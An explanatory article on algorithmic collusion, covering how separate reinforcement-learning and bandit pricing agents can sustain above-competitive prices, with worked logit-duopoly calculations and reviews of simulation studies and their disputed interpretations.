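# Collusion among pricing algorithms: how separate learning agents raise prices together, and what inspecting each one can show

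## What is collusion when nobody has agreed to anything?

Economists and competition lawyers use the term "algorithmic collusion" for high prices that arise when rival sellers leave their pricing to software. Hotels and airlines have used pricing programs for decades, and online sellers and fuel stations later adopted them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind most of the current debate, cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote, while newer ones can learn by trying prices, recording the profits and shifting towards the most profitable prices. The worry is that two of these learning programs, each built only to maximise its owner's profit, may settle near the price a cartel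 would choose.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes a hypothetical case from the firms' point of view. Two online booksellers each buy a learning program. Neither manager knows that the other has bought one, and neither understands how the program works. Profits dip a little at first, then prices rise and stay high, and both managers keep the software. Their customers now pay roughly what they would pay a cartel, although the managers have never communicated.

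In explicit collusion, competitors communicate and agree to restrain competition, while in tacit collusion they keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues explained to the European Commission in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003) that economists call the tacit kind collusion only because its outcome can resemble a cartel's. They thought "tacit coordination" might be a better term for lawyers, since competition law generally requires an agreement.

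High prices alone do not establish collusion. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone when the game is played once, and any higher price is supracompetitive. Harrington points out that sellers could reach supracompetitive prices by lobbying the government for a price floor, which nobody would call collusion. He uses the word only when sellers follow pricing rules that reward a firm for staying at the high price and punish it for leaving. Such a reward-punishment scheme makes price cuts unprofitable because rivals respond with low prices before (in most versions) returning to high ones. He adds that a firm would adopt such a rule only if it believed that its rivals had adopted one too, so collusion requires some mutual understanding. It is unclear what mutual understanding would mean for two computer programs.

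Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition for a practical reason. If a price is high because the software has missed a profitable cut, the owner has good reason to replace the software, but better software will not lower a price that is high because a cut would bring retaliation. Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against conflating the two ideas, but then uses "algorithmic collusion" for the high prices alone. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, count at least three phenomena that go by the name. A reported finding of "collusion" may therefore be only a finding about prices.

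### Separate learners and shared software

Software can raise prices in two ways. In one, illustrated by Harrington's booksellers, the programs are independent learners. Each program serves one seller, pursues that seller's profit and learns from that seller's experience, and the market is the only link between them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes this case as having no communication, shared data or instruction to collude.

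Shared pricing software is one vendor's program that recommends or sets prices for several competitors. Because one company designs the pricing for all of them, higher prices need not emerge through trial and error. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, grants that sellers may have efficiency reasons to outsource their pricing, but private plaintiffs have sued, claiming that a vendor and its customers had an unlawful agreement. *Learning to Charge More* cites theoretical work by Harrington in which the vendor's most profitable design also raises the industry's profit and leaves consumers worse off.

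Evidence about firms that share pricing software does not carry over to separate learning agents, or vice versa. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), for instance, mentions together the higher margins at German fuel stations that adopted pricing software and the higher US rents associated with common rental software. Both are reasons for concern, but the rent findings involve a common vendor, so they cannot show whether separate learners reach high prices on their own.

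Two sellers can also run the same kind of algorithm without sharing software in this sense. In most simulations they do, and each copy keeps its own records and sets prices to increase its own seller's profit. Collusion that uses software can also be an ordinary cartel. *Learning to Charge More* recounts the Topkins case, in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

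### A market with two sellers

Much of the simulation work uses one small market, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, give all its parameters. Two sellers each offer a product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make. A buyer takes one of the products or neither. Logit demand, a standard formula for turning prices into market shares, gives each seller a weight that falls as its price p rises:

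w = e^((2 − p) / 0.25)

Seller 1's share of the buyers is then

q₁ = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1)

where the 1 stands for buying nothing, an option whose quality is set at 0. The 0.25 measures differentiation, and a smaller number would make buyers quicker to switch over a small difference in price. Profit per period is (p − 1) × q.

A seller who raises its price earns more on each customer but loses some customers. For a seller acting alone, these effects balance where p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q₁). Solving this for both sellers at once gives the competitive price, about 1.473, at which each serves 47% of potential customers. An owner of both products loses a customer only when that customer buys neither, so the condition becomes p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q₁ − q₂). This gives the monopoly price, about 1.925, which maximises joint profit. Each seller's profit is 51% higher there than at the competitive price,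 and 27% of potential customers buy nothing.

The price of 1.925 is not stable in a single round. If seller 2 charges it, seller 1 earns the most by cutting its own price to about 1.662, which wins it 62% of the buyers.

| | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 | 0.2229 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 |
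| Seller 1 undercuts for one period | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.4117 | 0.2008 |

Now let the sellers meet again and again, and give them the rule that Harrington uses as his simple example. Each charges the high price for as long as everyone has done so, and after any undercut it charges the competitive price for ever. Whether the threat works depends on how much a seller cares about later profits. The discount factor δ expresses this: one unit of profit next period is worth δ units now. Staying at the monopoly price is worth 0.3375 / (1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth 0.4117 now and the competitive profit ever after, which comes to 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229 / (1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

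δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742 / 0.1888 ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues report a threshold of about 40% for the same market, which is low. Ivaldi and colleagues' method converts a discount factor of 0.39 to an interest rate of roughly 154% per period, where a period might be a day or an hour. The threshold is also lower than the 0.5 that they derive for two sellers of identical goods, where a tiny price cut captures the whole market. With n sellers of identical goods, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is one reason collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. At the discount factor of 0.95 that the simulations normally use, the future losses from one undercut are worth about 29 times the immediate gain.

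A threat must also be one that the sellers would want to carry out. This one is, because once both charge 1.473, neither gains by changing its price alone. Shorter punishments can also work, such as a brief price war followed by a return to high prices.

This shows only that high prices can last once the sellers have the right rules. Charging 1.473 forever is also an equilibrium of the same repeated game, as are many patterns in between. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory explains little about how an industry comes to coordinate on one of them. The learning simulations are meant to help explain this.

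### Two scales for the same outcome

Researchers report how far the sellers have got on one of two scales. The profit gain places the average profit per seller, π, between the competitive and the monopoly level:

profit gain = (π − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229)

The collusion index does the same for the average price:

collusion index = (p − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The profit gain and the collusion index both run from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level, but the same outcome can give different values on each. In their main duopoly experiment, Calvano and colleagues found an average profit gain of 85%, which means a profit of 0.2229 + 0.85 × 0.1146, or about 0.320 per seller. If both sellers charge the same price, that price is about 1.77, some 20% above the competitive one, and the collusion index is only about 0.65. The index is lower because profit changes little near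 the monopoly price, so the last third of the price rise adds just 15% of the extra profit. The mean collusion index of 0.67 that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso obtain in the same market is therefore about the same effect as the 85% profit gain.

The labels add to the confusion. Conjeaud and colleagues and Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, both call the profit measure a "collusion index". Lee also reports a price index, which is useful because the profit measure turns negative both when prices fall below the competitive level and when they rise so far above the monopoly level that buyers leave.

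### How a Q-learning agent sets its price

Most of the simulated sellers use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of running estimates of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. In the standard duopoly, the situation is the pair of prices from the last period, and each seller can choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The table therefore has 15 × 15 = 225 rows, one per situation, and 15 columns, one per price, for a total of 3,375 cells. The agent's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into its next price, is to look up the row for the current situation and charge the price with the highest entry.

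After each period the agent revises one cell, the one for the situation s it was in and the price p it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest entry in the next row]

The learning rate α, often 0.15 in this work, sets the weight of the new experience. The term in brackets is the profit just earned plus the agent's current estimate of what the next situation is worth.

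Some invented entries show how the rule works. With δ at 0.95, earning the monopoly profit for ever is worth 6.75 and earning the competitive profit is worth 4.46, so sensible entries lie mostly between those values. Suppose that both sellers charged 1.925 last period and that the agent now tries 1.662 (ignoring that the grid of 15 prices contains neither exactly). It earns 0.4117. If the entry for this move was 6.00 and the best entry in the next row is 5.50, the new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.4117 + 0.95 × 5.50), or about 5.95. The entry has fallen even though the agent has just earned the most it could earn in one period, because the situation it landed in is worth less. If the rival tends to answer cuts with low prices, the lost profit lowers the entries for cuts in this way, even though no line of code is about rivals or punishment.

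The other 3,374 cells stay the same, which is why the method is slow. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, behaviour typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

An agent that always charged the price that looked best would never learn how profitable the others are. It therefore explores by sometimes picking a price at random to see what profit it earns. In the usual scheme, the agent explores with probability e^(−βt) in period t. The main experiment of Calvano and colleagues uses a β of 0.000004, so two thirds of the choices are still random after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million. Random choices alone take the agent to each cell about 20 times on average, enough to reduce the weight of the cell's arbitrary starting value to under 4%.

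Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a single agent's entries converge to the true values, and so reveal the best policy, if the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof assumes that the reward and the next situation depend only on the current situation and the agent's own action, with probabilities that never change. A rival with a fixed policy fits this assumption because it is just another part of the agent's surroundings.

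A rival who is also learning does not provide a stable environment. Take the cell for charging 1.662 after both sellers charged 1.925. That price earns 0.4117 if the rival stays at 1.925, but only about 0.20 if the rival has since learned to answer the same situation with 1.473. The cell blends both experiences, including some from a policy the rival has already dropped. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) explains that the other learners' changing policies are part of each learner's environment, so the guarantees for a stable environment do not apply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the assumption of a stationary environment false for independent learners. The pricing simulations also keep α constant and let exploration die out, so they would not meet the theorem's conditions even against a fixed rival. That seems the smaller problem, because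 no choice of α or β makes the theorem apply while the rival keeps changing.

Two Q-learning sellers may never settle, and even if they do, neither has necessarily found its best response, the policy that earns the most against the other's fixed policy. Calvano and colleagues could check this only afterwards, by freezing one agent's policy and computing the best response to it. The same price of 1.77 could result from a threat that both agents have learned or from their failure to discover a profitable price cut.

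## What did learning agents do in simulated markets?

*Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) was the first paper to show Q-learning agents earning more than the competitive profit in a standard repeated market. Its firms compete by choosing how much to produce, which is called Cournot competition. The price falls as total output rises, so firms can raise it by producing less.

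The price was 40 minus total output, and each unit cost 4 to make. Two firms would produce a total of 24 units at the competitive level and 18 if they acted as a monopolist. Each run lasted a million periods, and the agents explored less over time. Some agents had no memory. They kept a single estimate for each output level and could not react to anything a rival had done, but they still restricted output. *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Waltman's 2011 thesis, which reprints the paper, reports an average of 20.8 units for two memoryless firms with a learning rate of 0.5. Firms that remembered the last period and cared about future profits averaged 19.6. The corresponding profit gains are about 74% and 83%.

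Waltman and Kaymak called all of this collusion, by which they meant any joint profit above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues objected that an agent without memory cannot punish anyone, so the memoryless firms may have failed to find their most profitable output. If so, the same failure could explain most of what the firms with memory did. Calvano and colleagues also wrote that output fell further when the agents were short-sighted and had no memory, but Waltman and Kaymak's figures only partly support this. At a learning rate of 0.5, memoryless firms produced less than far-sighted ones in markets of four and five firms, but more in markets of two and six.

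Waltman and Kaymak proposed an explanation that doesn't involve punishment. The lower an agent's profit estimate for an output, the less likely it is to try that output. Suppose that two firms can each produce either 12 units, the competitive amount, or 10. Each earns 144 if both produce 12 and 160 if both produce 10, while a firm that produces 10 against a rival's 12 earns 140. When both produce 12, switching to 10 looks at most 4 worse, so both firms occasionally try it in the same period and earn 160. When both produce 10, the estimate for 12 is usually near 144, which is 16 worse, so the firms almost never try it. Two firms are more likely to both try something that looks 4 worse than one firm is to try something that looks 16 worse, so as exploration fades the pair spends nearly all its time at 10. This requires a learning rate above 0.2, so that earning 160 once is enough to make 10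 look better than 12. When the probability of exploring was fixed, the firms in Waltman and Kaymak's simulations spent most of their time at the competitive output.

### Prices in the standard duopoly

Calvano and colleagues examined the agents' policies as well as their prices to find out whether high prices depended on threats. They used the price-setting duopoly and the 225-row tables from the previous section. Each cell of an agent's table started at the value its price would have if the rival always chose at random. The two agents then played until neither agent's policy had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. The researchers capped sessions at a billion periods, but nearly all settled long before that.

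The learning rate α and the speed β at which exploration fades are both arbitrary, so the researchers tried 100 values of each, with α ranging from 0.025 to 0.25. Random choices alone take an agent to each cell about 450 times when exploration fades slowest and about 4 times when it fades fastest, which the researchers consider barely enough for decent learning. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations, or ten million in all.

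The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across this whole grid. Prices almost always ended above the competitive level and rarely reached the monopoly level. Profits tended to be highest when agents explored a lot and updated slowly, but exploring too much or updating too slowly reduced them. The range of profit gains is narrow given that exploration varied about a hundredfold, so it is hard to argue that the result came from a lucky choice of settings.

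Most of their detailed analysis uses one point of the grid, the main experiment's setting, where the profit gain was 85%. The two agents start out identical, but they ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of these sessions. In another 37%, each charged a constant price, but the two prices differed. Prices alternated between two pairs of values in 24% of sessions and went through longer cycles in 12%. The authors suggest that the two-period cycles may circle a target price that is not among those the agents can choose. The longer cycles look more like imperfect coordination, and the profit gain in those sessions was lower, at 79%.

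If threats hold these prices up, prices should fall when threats cannot work. When the researchers removed the agents' memory, the profit gain dropped to slightly more than rounding alone would produce. (Two sellers who both charge the next grid price above the competitive one already have a profit gain of about 12%.) When they instead made the agents less patient by lowering the discount factor, the profit gain fell smoothly, reaching 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. This is just under the threshold of about 0.39, below which the simple threat in the previous section stops working. Contrary to theory, the profit gain rose slightly again at still lower discount factors. The researchers think this happens because a lower discount factor also makes the agents in effect update faster, which hampers learning while exploration is heavy.

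So memoryless agents priced almost competitively in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, whereas Waltman and Kaymak's came most of the way to the monopoly outcome. The difference may come from how the agents explore. Calvano and colleagues' agents explore on a preset schedule, however bad a price looks, so they lack the feature that Waltman and Kaymak's explanation depends on. But the two studies also differ in whether sellers choose prices or quantities, so exploration may not be the whole reason.

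### Forcing a price cut

The researchers then tested the threats directly. Once a pair had settled, they overrode one agent's price for a single period and let both agents follow their learned policies from then on. The resulting path of prices is called the impulse response.

In the example below, two sellers have settled at a price of 1.78, the most common outcome among sessions where both charge the same price. The prices come from Calvano and colleagues, and putting them into the demand formula gives the profits.

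- **Period 0.** Both sellers charge 1.78 and each earns 0.322.
- **Period 1.** The researchers make one seller charge 1.62, the price on the grid that earns the most against 1.78. It earns 0.354, and its rival, still at 1.78, earns 0.238.
- **Period 2.** The rival cuts its price by 13%, to about 1.54. The first seller, now free to choose, goes down further too, to about 1.56, and earns roughly 0.25. It has lost about 0.07 compared with staying at 1.78, more than twice what it gained in period 1.
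- **Period 3 onwards.** Both prices climb back. In most cases they have returned within five to seven periods.

Altogether, this cut costs the seller about 3% of its discounted profits, or about 0.19, which is six times the one-period gain. Across all 1,000 sessions, cutting to the most profitable one-period price lost money in more than 95% of cases, and cuts of other sizes almost always lost money too. Forcing the low price for five periods instead of one gave a similar pattern.

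None of the pairs learned the textbook punishment of charging the competitive price forever after a single undercut. Calvano and colleagues explain that such a pair would not have stayed at high prices during training, because sooner or later one agent would have cut its price at random, and both would then have been stuck at the competitive price. The agents instead learned short, mild punishments, during which prices stayed well above the competitive level.

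The response to small price cuts suggests that the sellers' price drops are punishment, and not just part of a stable system's drift back to its resting point after any push. When the researchers lower one seller's price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers drop to about 1.55 in the next period, far below the initial cut. If the system were merely drifting back, the price should go straight up again. The researchers call this drop "overshooting" and argue that it makes perfect sense as part of a punishment and is hard to explain otherwise. They also found that across the grid of learning parameters, harsher punishments went with higher profit gains, with a correlation of 0.76.

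The overshooting seems to rule out a smooth drift back. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that any unfamiliar situation sends the agents to some moderately low price. In the detailed figures in Calvano and colleagues' 2019 draft, the rival's responding price hardly depends on the size of the cut and averages between about 1.5 and 1.6 whatever price the pair started from. Some of the 0.76 correlation may therefore be arithmetic, since a higher price has further to fall to reach that range. The forced cuts establish that undercutting would be unprofitable against the policy the rival has learned. They don't show whether the agents price high for that reason, and several later papers explain the high prices without any punishment.

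### Could either seller do better?

Calvano and colleagues checked whether a seller could still profit from some other change. They froze one agent's policy and solved a system of linear equations for the true long-run value of every cell in the other agent's table. The highest value in each row gives the best response.

In 50.5% of the sessions in the main setting, both agents were playing best responses at the prices they actually charged, and in the rest they were close to doing so. On average, an agent lost 0.2% of its discounted profits by not playing its best response, and the average did not exceed 1.2% in any setting on the grid. Often the agent's only error was choosing the available price just above the ideal one when the price just below was better, or the reverse. With much less exploration, equilibrium was considerably rarer, though the losses stayed small.

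The sessions that passed this check had an average profit gain of 85.4%, compared with 84.9% for all sessions. If mistakes were keeping prices high, the sessions without mistakes should have had a noticeably lower average.

The agents did worse in situations that they no longer visited, which include the punishments for price cuts. The two agents very rarely both played best responses in all 225 situations, and the average loss over all situations was 1.8%. Many agents could have gained a little by responding differently to a price cut, so punishing it was not strictly in their interest. But the programs follow their tables and punish anyway, so a rival still faces the threat.

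### Less convenient markets

The standard duopoly has two identical sellers and constant demand, which makes it about as favourable to collusion as a market can be. The researchers therefore changed one feature at a time, keeping the learning parameters of the main setting.

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
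| Random demand, smaller shocks | 80% |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 70% |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Identical products | Over 77% |

Collusion should in theory get harder with more sellers, but part of the drop in profit gain from 85% to 56% probably comes from poorer learning. A third seller increases each agent's table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, while the total amount of exploration stays the same. When the researchers let three agents explore more, the profit gain rose to nearly 75%. Groups of three also punished price cuts for longer and generally more harshly than pairs did. The researchers compare this with early laboratory experiments, in which people rarely colluded tacitly in groups of three and almost never in groups of four or more. In some newer experiments,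 people did about as well as the algorithms.

The finer grid of 100 prices also gives agents that cannot communicate many more ways to miscoordinate, but it gives them far more cells to learn about too. The result doesn't separate these two effects, because the 70% in the table is for agents whose exploration fades as quickly as before, so they explore each cell much less.

Unequal costs are thought to hinder collusion because sellers must agree on how to share the profits as well as how high to set prices. The agents managed both, but inefficiently. Joint profit would be highest if the low-cost seller sold more and the high-cost seller sold less, but the agents settled on prices that favoured the high-cost seller. With unit costs of 1 and 0.5, the ratio of actual to competitive profit was 1.27 times as high for the high-cost seller as for the low-cost seller. Much of the lower profit gain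 therefore reflects how they split the market rather than a failure to coordinate.

In the random-demand experiments, the appeal of not buying varied from period to period, and sellers set their prices before they could observe it. This variation reduced profits but changed little else.

The evidence of collusion was weakest when one seller entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. In fewer than 10% of these sessions, both agents played best responses at the prices they charged. Punishments were mild, and a forced price cut was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases. Yet Calvano and colleagues report in their draft that the average profit gain was about 58%. Because much of the evidence for punishment is gone, it is hard to call the whole 58% collusion under their own definition. They attribute the weaker results to the larger table and the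 added uncertainty, which suggests that the agents learned less well.

### Sellers that take turns

All these agents set their prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, thought competing programs were unlikely to do this, so the two sellers in his simulations take turns. Each price lasts two periods, and the seller whose turn it is sees only its rival's current price.

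The products are identical and cost nothing to produce. Buyers purchase 1 − p units at the lower price p. The cheaper seller serves all buyers, and sellers at the same price split them equally. In the main experiment, the sellers choose among seven prices from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, so each agent has only 49 cells to learn. At the monopoly price of 0.5, each seller earns 0.125 per period. Klein's competitive benchmark is a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price. Each seller earns about 0.061 per period in this cycle. The benchmark is more demanding than pricing at cost, against which almost any outcome would look collusive.

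Klein ran 1,000 sessions of 500,000 periods each. In 667 of them the agents ended in an equilibrium with profits above the benchmark, and in 241 of those they charged the monopoly price. Klein then forced a price cut in these 241 sessions. A seller that drops from 0.5 to 0.33 takes every customer and earns 0.222 for that period instead of 0.125. The cut still led to a net loss, because it set off a downward spiral in prices before they recovered. In each session, the price jumps straight back to 0.5 after several periods of low prices. The recovery looks gradual when averaged over the sessions because the jumps come at different times.

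The outcome changed when Klein divided the same price range into 24 steps instead of six. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but almost no session ended in an equilibrium. Instead, prices moved in cycles, falling a little at a time and then jumping up. The same seller always made the costly jump, while the other waited and profited. The waiting seller was usually playing its best response, but the seller that jumped could have earned more. The same learning method therefore led to high prices on both grids, but to collusion in the strict sense only on the coarse one.

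Researchers disagree about which timing is more realistic. Calvano and colleagues object that software can change prices very quickly, and that committing to a price for two periods may make coordination easier. Klein counters that their agents need to remember past prices that no longer affect anyone's profit, while his do not. Since his agents still collude, the result at least does not depend on simultaneous pricing or on that kind of memory.

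### How long the learning takes

The most obvious practical weakness is that the agents learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this from the start, describing their work as a proof of concept that focuses more on what the agents eventually learn than on how fast they learn it. Sessions took from about 400,000 periods, when exploration was limited, to several million. The average was 850,000 at the midpoint of their grid, where α was 0.125 and β was 0.00001.

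850,000 periods would take about 19 months if the sellers changed prices every minute, and 97 years if they changed them every hour. Exploration causes most of the delay, because an agent that still makes many random choices keeps changing the conditions its rival is learning to respond to. In an average session, the 100,000 unchanged periods would begin at period 750,000, when only about one choice in 1,800 is still random.

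Calvano and colleagues argue that the delay may matter less than it seems. Profits start to rise well before the policies settle, even after allowing for the random choices that keep early prices high. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation first, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing time, although the agents would then have to adapt to rivals they had not trained with. Faster learning methods also exist, but the researchers leave them to later work and call the time scale an open issue.

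*Artificial Collusion*, a later paper in *Management Science*, concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. At the discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away is worth 0.6% of the same profit today, but the agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning.

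## How can prices rise without any threat of punishment?

Simpler programs can reach high prices much sooner than agents that must learn to punish. Some keep no record of past prices and others ignore their rivals, so they cannot punish a price cut. Their prices usually stay high because the programs wrongly estimate how much a lower price would earn.

### Learning only from the price charged

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes simulated two sellers that could not punish each other and had no reason to. Each seller's algorithm stores only one profit estimate per price and aims only to maximize current profit. The goods are identical and cost 2 each to make. Buyers take one unit per period from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 10, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. The monopoly price is therefore 10, while competitive prices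 are just above 2.

The agents always charge the price with the highest estimate, so they never explore at random. They still try different prices because every estimate starts between 10 and 20, above any profit this market can yield. Each time an agent tries a price, the estimate for that price falls, and the agent switches once another price has a higher estimate. Computer scientists call this optimistic initialisation.

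With asynchronous updating, an agent revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged. With synchronous updating, it revises all its estimates, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. To calculate these profits, the agent has to see the rival's price and know how demand works.

The asynchronous agents stopped changing their prices within about 4,600 periods. Over 100 runs, their median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. The synchronous agents settled at 2.13 in every run, after about 105 periods.

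Asynchronous agents can keep charging a high price because they rely on profits they earned against prices their rivals no longer charge. Suppose that both sellers charge 8 and earn 3 each. A seller that charged 7.90 would win all the buyers and earn 5.90. But it may have tried 7.90 several times earlier, when its rival was charging even less, and earned nothing. If those attempts lowered its profit estimate for 7.90 to 2.5, below the 3 it earns at 8, it keeps charging 8 and never corrects the estimate. A synchronous agent would raise its estimate for 7.90 to 2.84 after one period at these prices and to 3.15 after two, and would then undercut its rival.

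Random exploration lowered prices only modestly, although Asker and colleagues let the asynchronous agents experiment for twice as long as they had needed to settle. Prices fell much more when the agents were programmed to assume that demand slopes downward. Under that assumption, a lower price would have sold at least as much as the price an agent charged, so the agent can correct any estimate that implies otherwise. Adding sellers also lowered prices, and groups of five showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level.

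Asker and colleagues doubt that real pricing programs are purely asynchronous. They point out that even a shopkeeper learns something about other prices from the sales at one price. They expect commercial software to fall between the two extremes, so 8.34 is a poor guide to how high real prices would go.

### How two agents' errors become linked

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain mathematically why asynchronous agents keep returning to the profitable outcome. They reduce the market to a game with two actions. Alice and Bob each have two dollars, which they can keep or invest in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally. Investing ("cooperating") plays the role of a high price, and keeping the money ("defecting") that of a low one. If both cooperate, each gets 2g, and if both defect,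 each gets 2. A lone defector gets 2 + g and a lone cooperator gets g. With g at 1.8, the payoffs are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | Alice 3.6, Bob 3.6 | Alice 1.8, Bob 3.8 |
| Alice defects | Alice 3.8, Bob 1.8 | Alice 2, Bob 2 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns 0.2 more by defecting, so a competent learner should defect. Each agent is a memoryless Q-learner with one estimate for each action. With probability ε it picks one of the two actions at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the higher estimate. If ε is 10%, it takes the action with the lower estimate in 5% of periods.

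A cycle then runs as follows (leaving out future payoffs, which do not change the logic):

1. Both agents cooperate. Their estimates for cooperation are about 3.5, slightly below 3.6 because the other agent occasionally defects. Their estimates for defection creep up towards 3.7, because a defector usually catches the other agent cooperating.
2. Alice's estimate for defection overtakes her estimate for cooperation, so she starts defecting. Bob now earns 1.8 from cooperating. His estimate for cooperation drops quickly, and he defects too.
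3. With both defecting, each earns about 2, and the estimates for defection fall fast. The estimates for cooperation barely move, because each agent now cooperates in only 5% of periods.
4. The estimates for defection fall below those for cooperation, and both agents go back to cooperating at nearly the same time.

Alice is comparing what she earned by cooperating while Bob cooperated, roughly 3.5, with what she earned by defecting while Bob defected, roughly 2. Cooperating therefore looks better to her, although defecting earns more against either of Bob's actions. She seldom learns how badly she would do by cooperating alone, because Bob goes back to cooperating when she does. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's payoff depends on both actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling".

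Enough exploration breaks the link. For two agents with the same starting estimates, and treating learning as a smooth process, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that cooperation can last only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g) / g)

The critical rate is about 67% when g is 1.8 and 18% when g is 1.2. At or above it, the agents always end up defecting. Below it, some starting estimates lead to defection, and others lead to a state in which the agents prefer cooperation at least half the time. With g at 1.8 and ε at 10%, the formula for that state gives a preference for cooperation about 99% of the time. Simulations of this kind usually set ε at 10% or less, far below the 67% critical rate. When the starting estimates differ, the system behaves chaotically, but the simulated averages are similar.

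Exploration matters because it determines how often an agent updates each estimate. With ε at 10%, the preferred action gets 19 times as many updates as the other. Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that an agent that updates both estimates at the same rate learns to defect, whichever algorithm its opponent uses. Synchronous updating does this, so the theorem explains why Asker and colleagues' synchronous agents competed.

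The outcome is less clear if exploration gradually dies out. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) cites two later proofs that defection is then the only stable outcome for agents that explore in this way. Simulated agents often behave differently, perhaps because the proofs describe a much longer run than any simulation covers.

### Price experiments that coincide

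Retailers often run automated price experiments as if they had no competitors. A common tool is the bandit algorithm, which treats each price as having a fixed but unknown average profit. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied what happens when two competing sellers both do this. Each sees only its own prices and profits, and treats the effects of the rival's price changes as random noise.

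Their sellers use an algorithm known as UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It scores each price by the average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried:

score = average profit + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The seller always charges the price with the highest score. The score of a neglected price therefore rises until the seller charges it again.

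With two prices and no noise in demand, the sellers start choosing the same price almost at once. Suppose they face Alice and Bob's payoffs and both try the high price first, then the low one. Both record 3.6 for the high price and 2 for the low one. UCB chooses at random only to break ties, so two sellers with identical records make identical choices from then on. Occasionally the bonus makes both try the low price in the same period, but they earn 2 again and return to the high price. Neither ever records the 3.8 it would earn by cutting its price alone. Even if the sellers start with opposite prices, their records match after two periods, and Hansen and colleagues prove that the share of low-price periods shrinks to zero.

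Noise gives the sellers different records, so they stop experimenting at the same time and each learns what it earns by cutting its price alone. The researchers tested this with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. They ran 500 simulations per setting, each lasting two million periods.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Simulations with the two prices within a cent | Share of attainable profit earned |
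|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

The attainable profit in the last column is what a seller could earn if it knew the demand and if its rival kept its prices unchanged. Prices are highest where the sellers fall furthest short of that profit, which fits the explanation that they are making a mistake.

Prices fell to about 0.41 when the sellers instead chose a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the one with the best average profit. This seems to conflict with spontaneous coupling, which survives far more exploration. The difference is probably because these sellers weight all past profits equally, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's agents give recent profits more weight. With equal weighting, each new trial changes a price's average more when the seller has tried that price less often, which roughly offsets the less frequent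 updates.

Researchers disagree about how common such coordinated experiments would be. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* found high prices only when all sellers ran the same version of certain algorithms, such as UCB, and these prices disappeared as more sellers joined. It concludes that the risk of algorithmic collusion is often overstated. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) is less reassuring, because a little asymmetry or random tie-breaking may not prevent the effect. In both papers, the risk is greatest when sellers use nearly identical software in a market with little noise.

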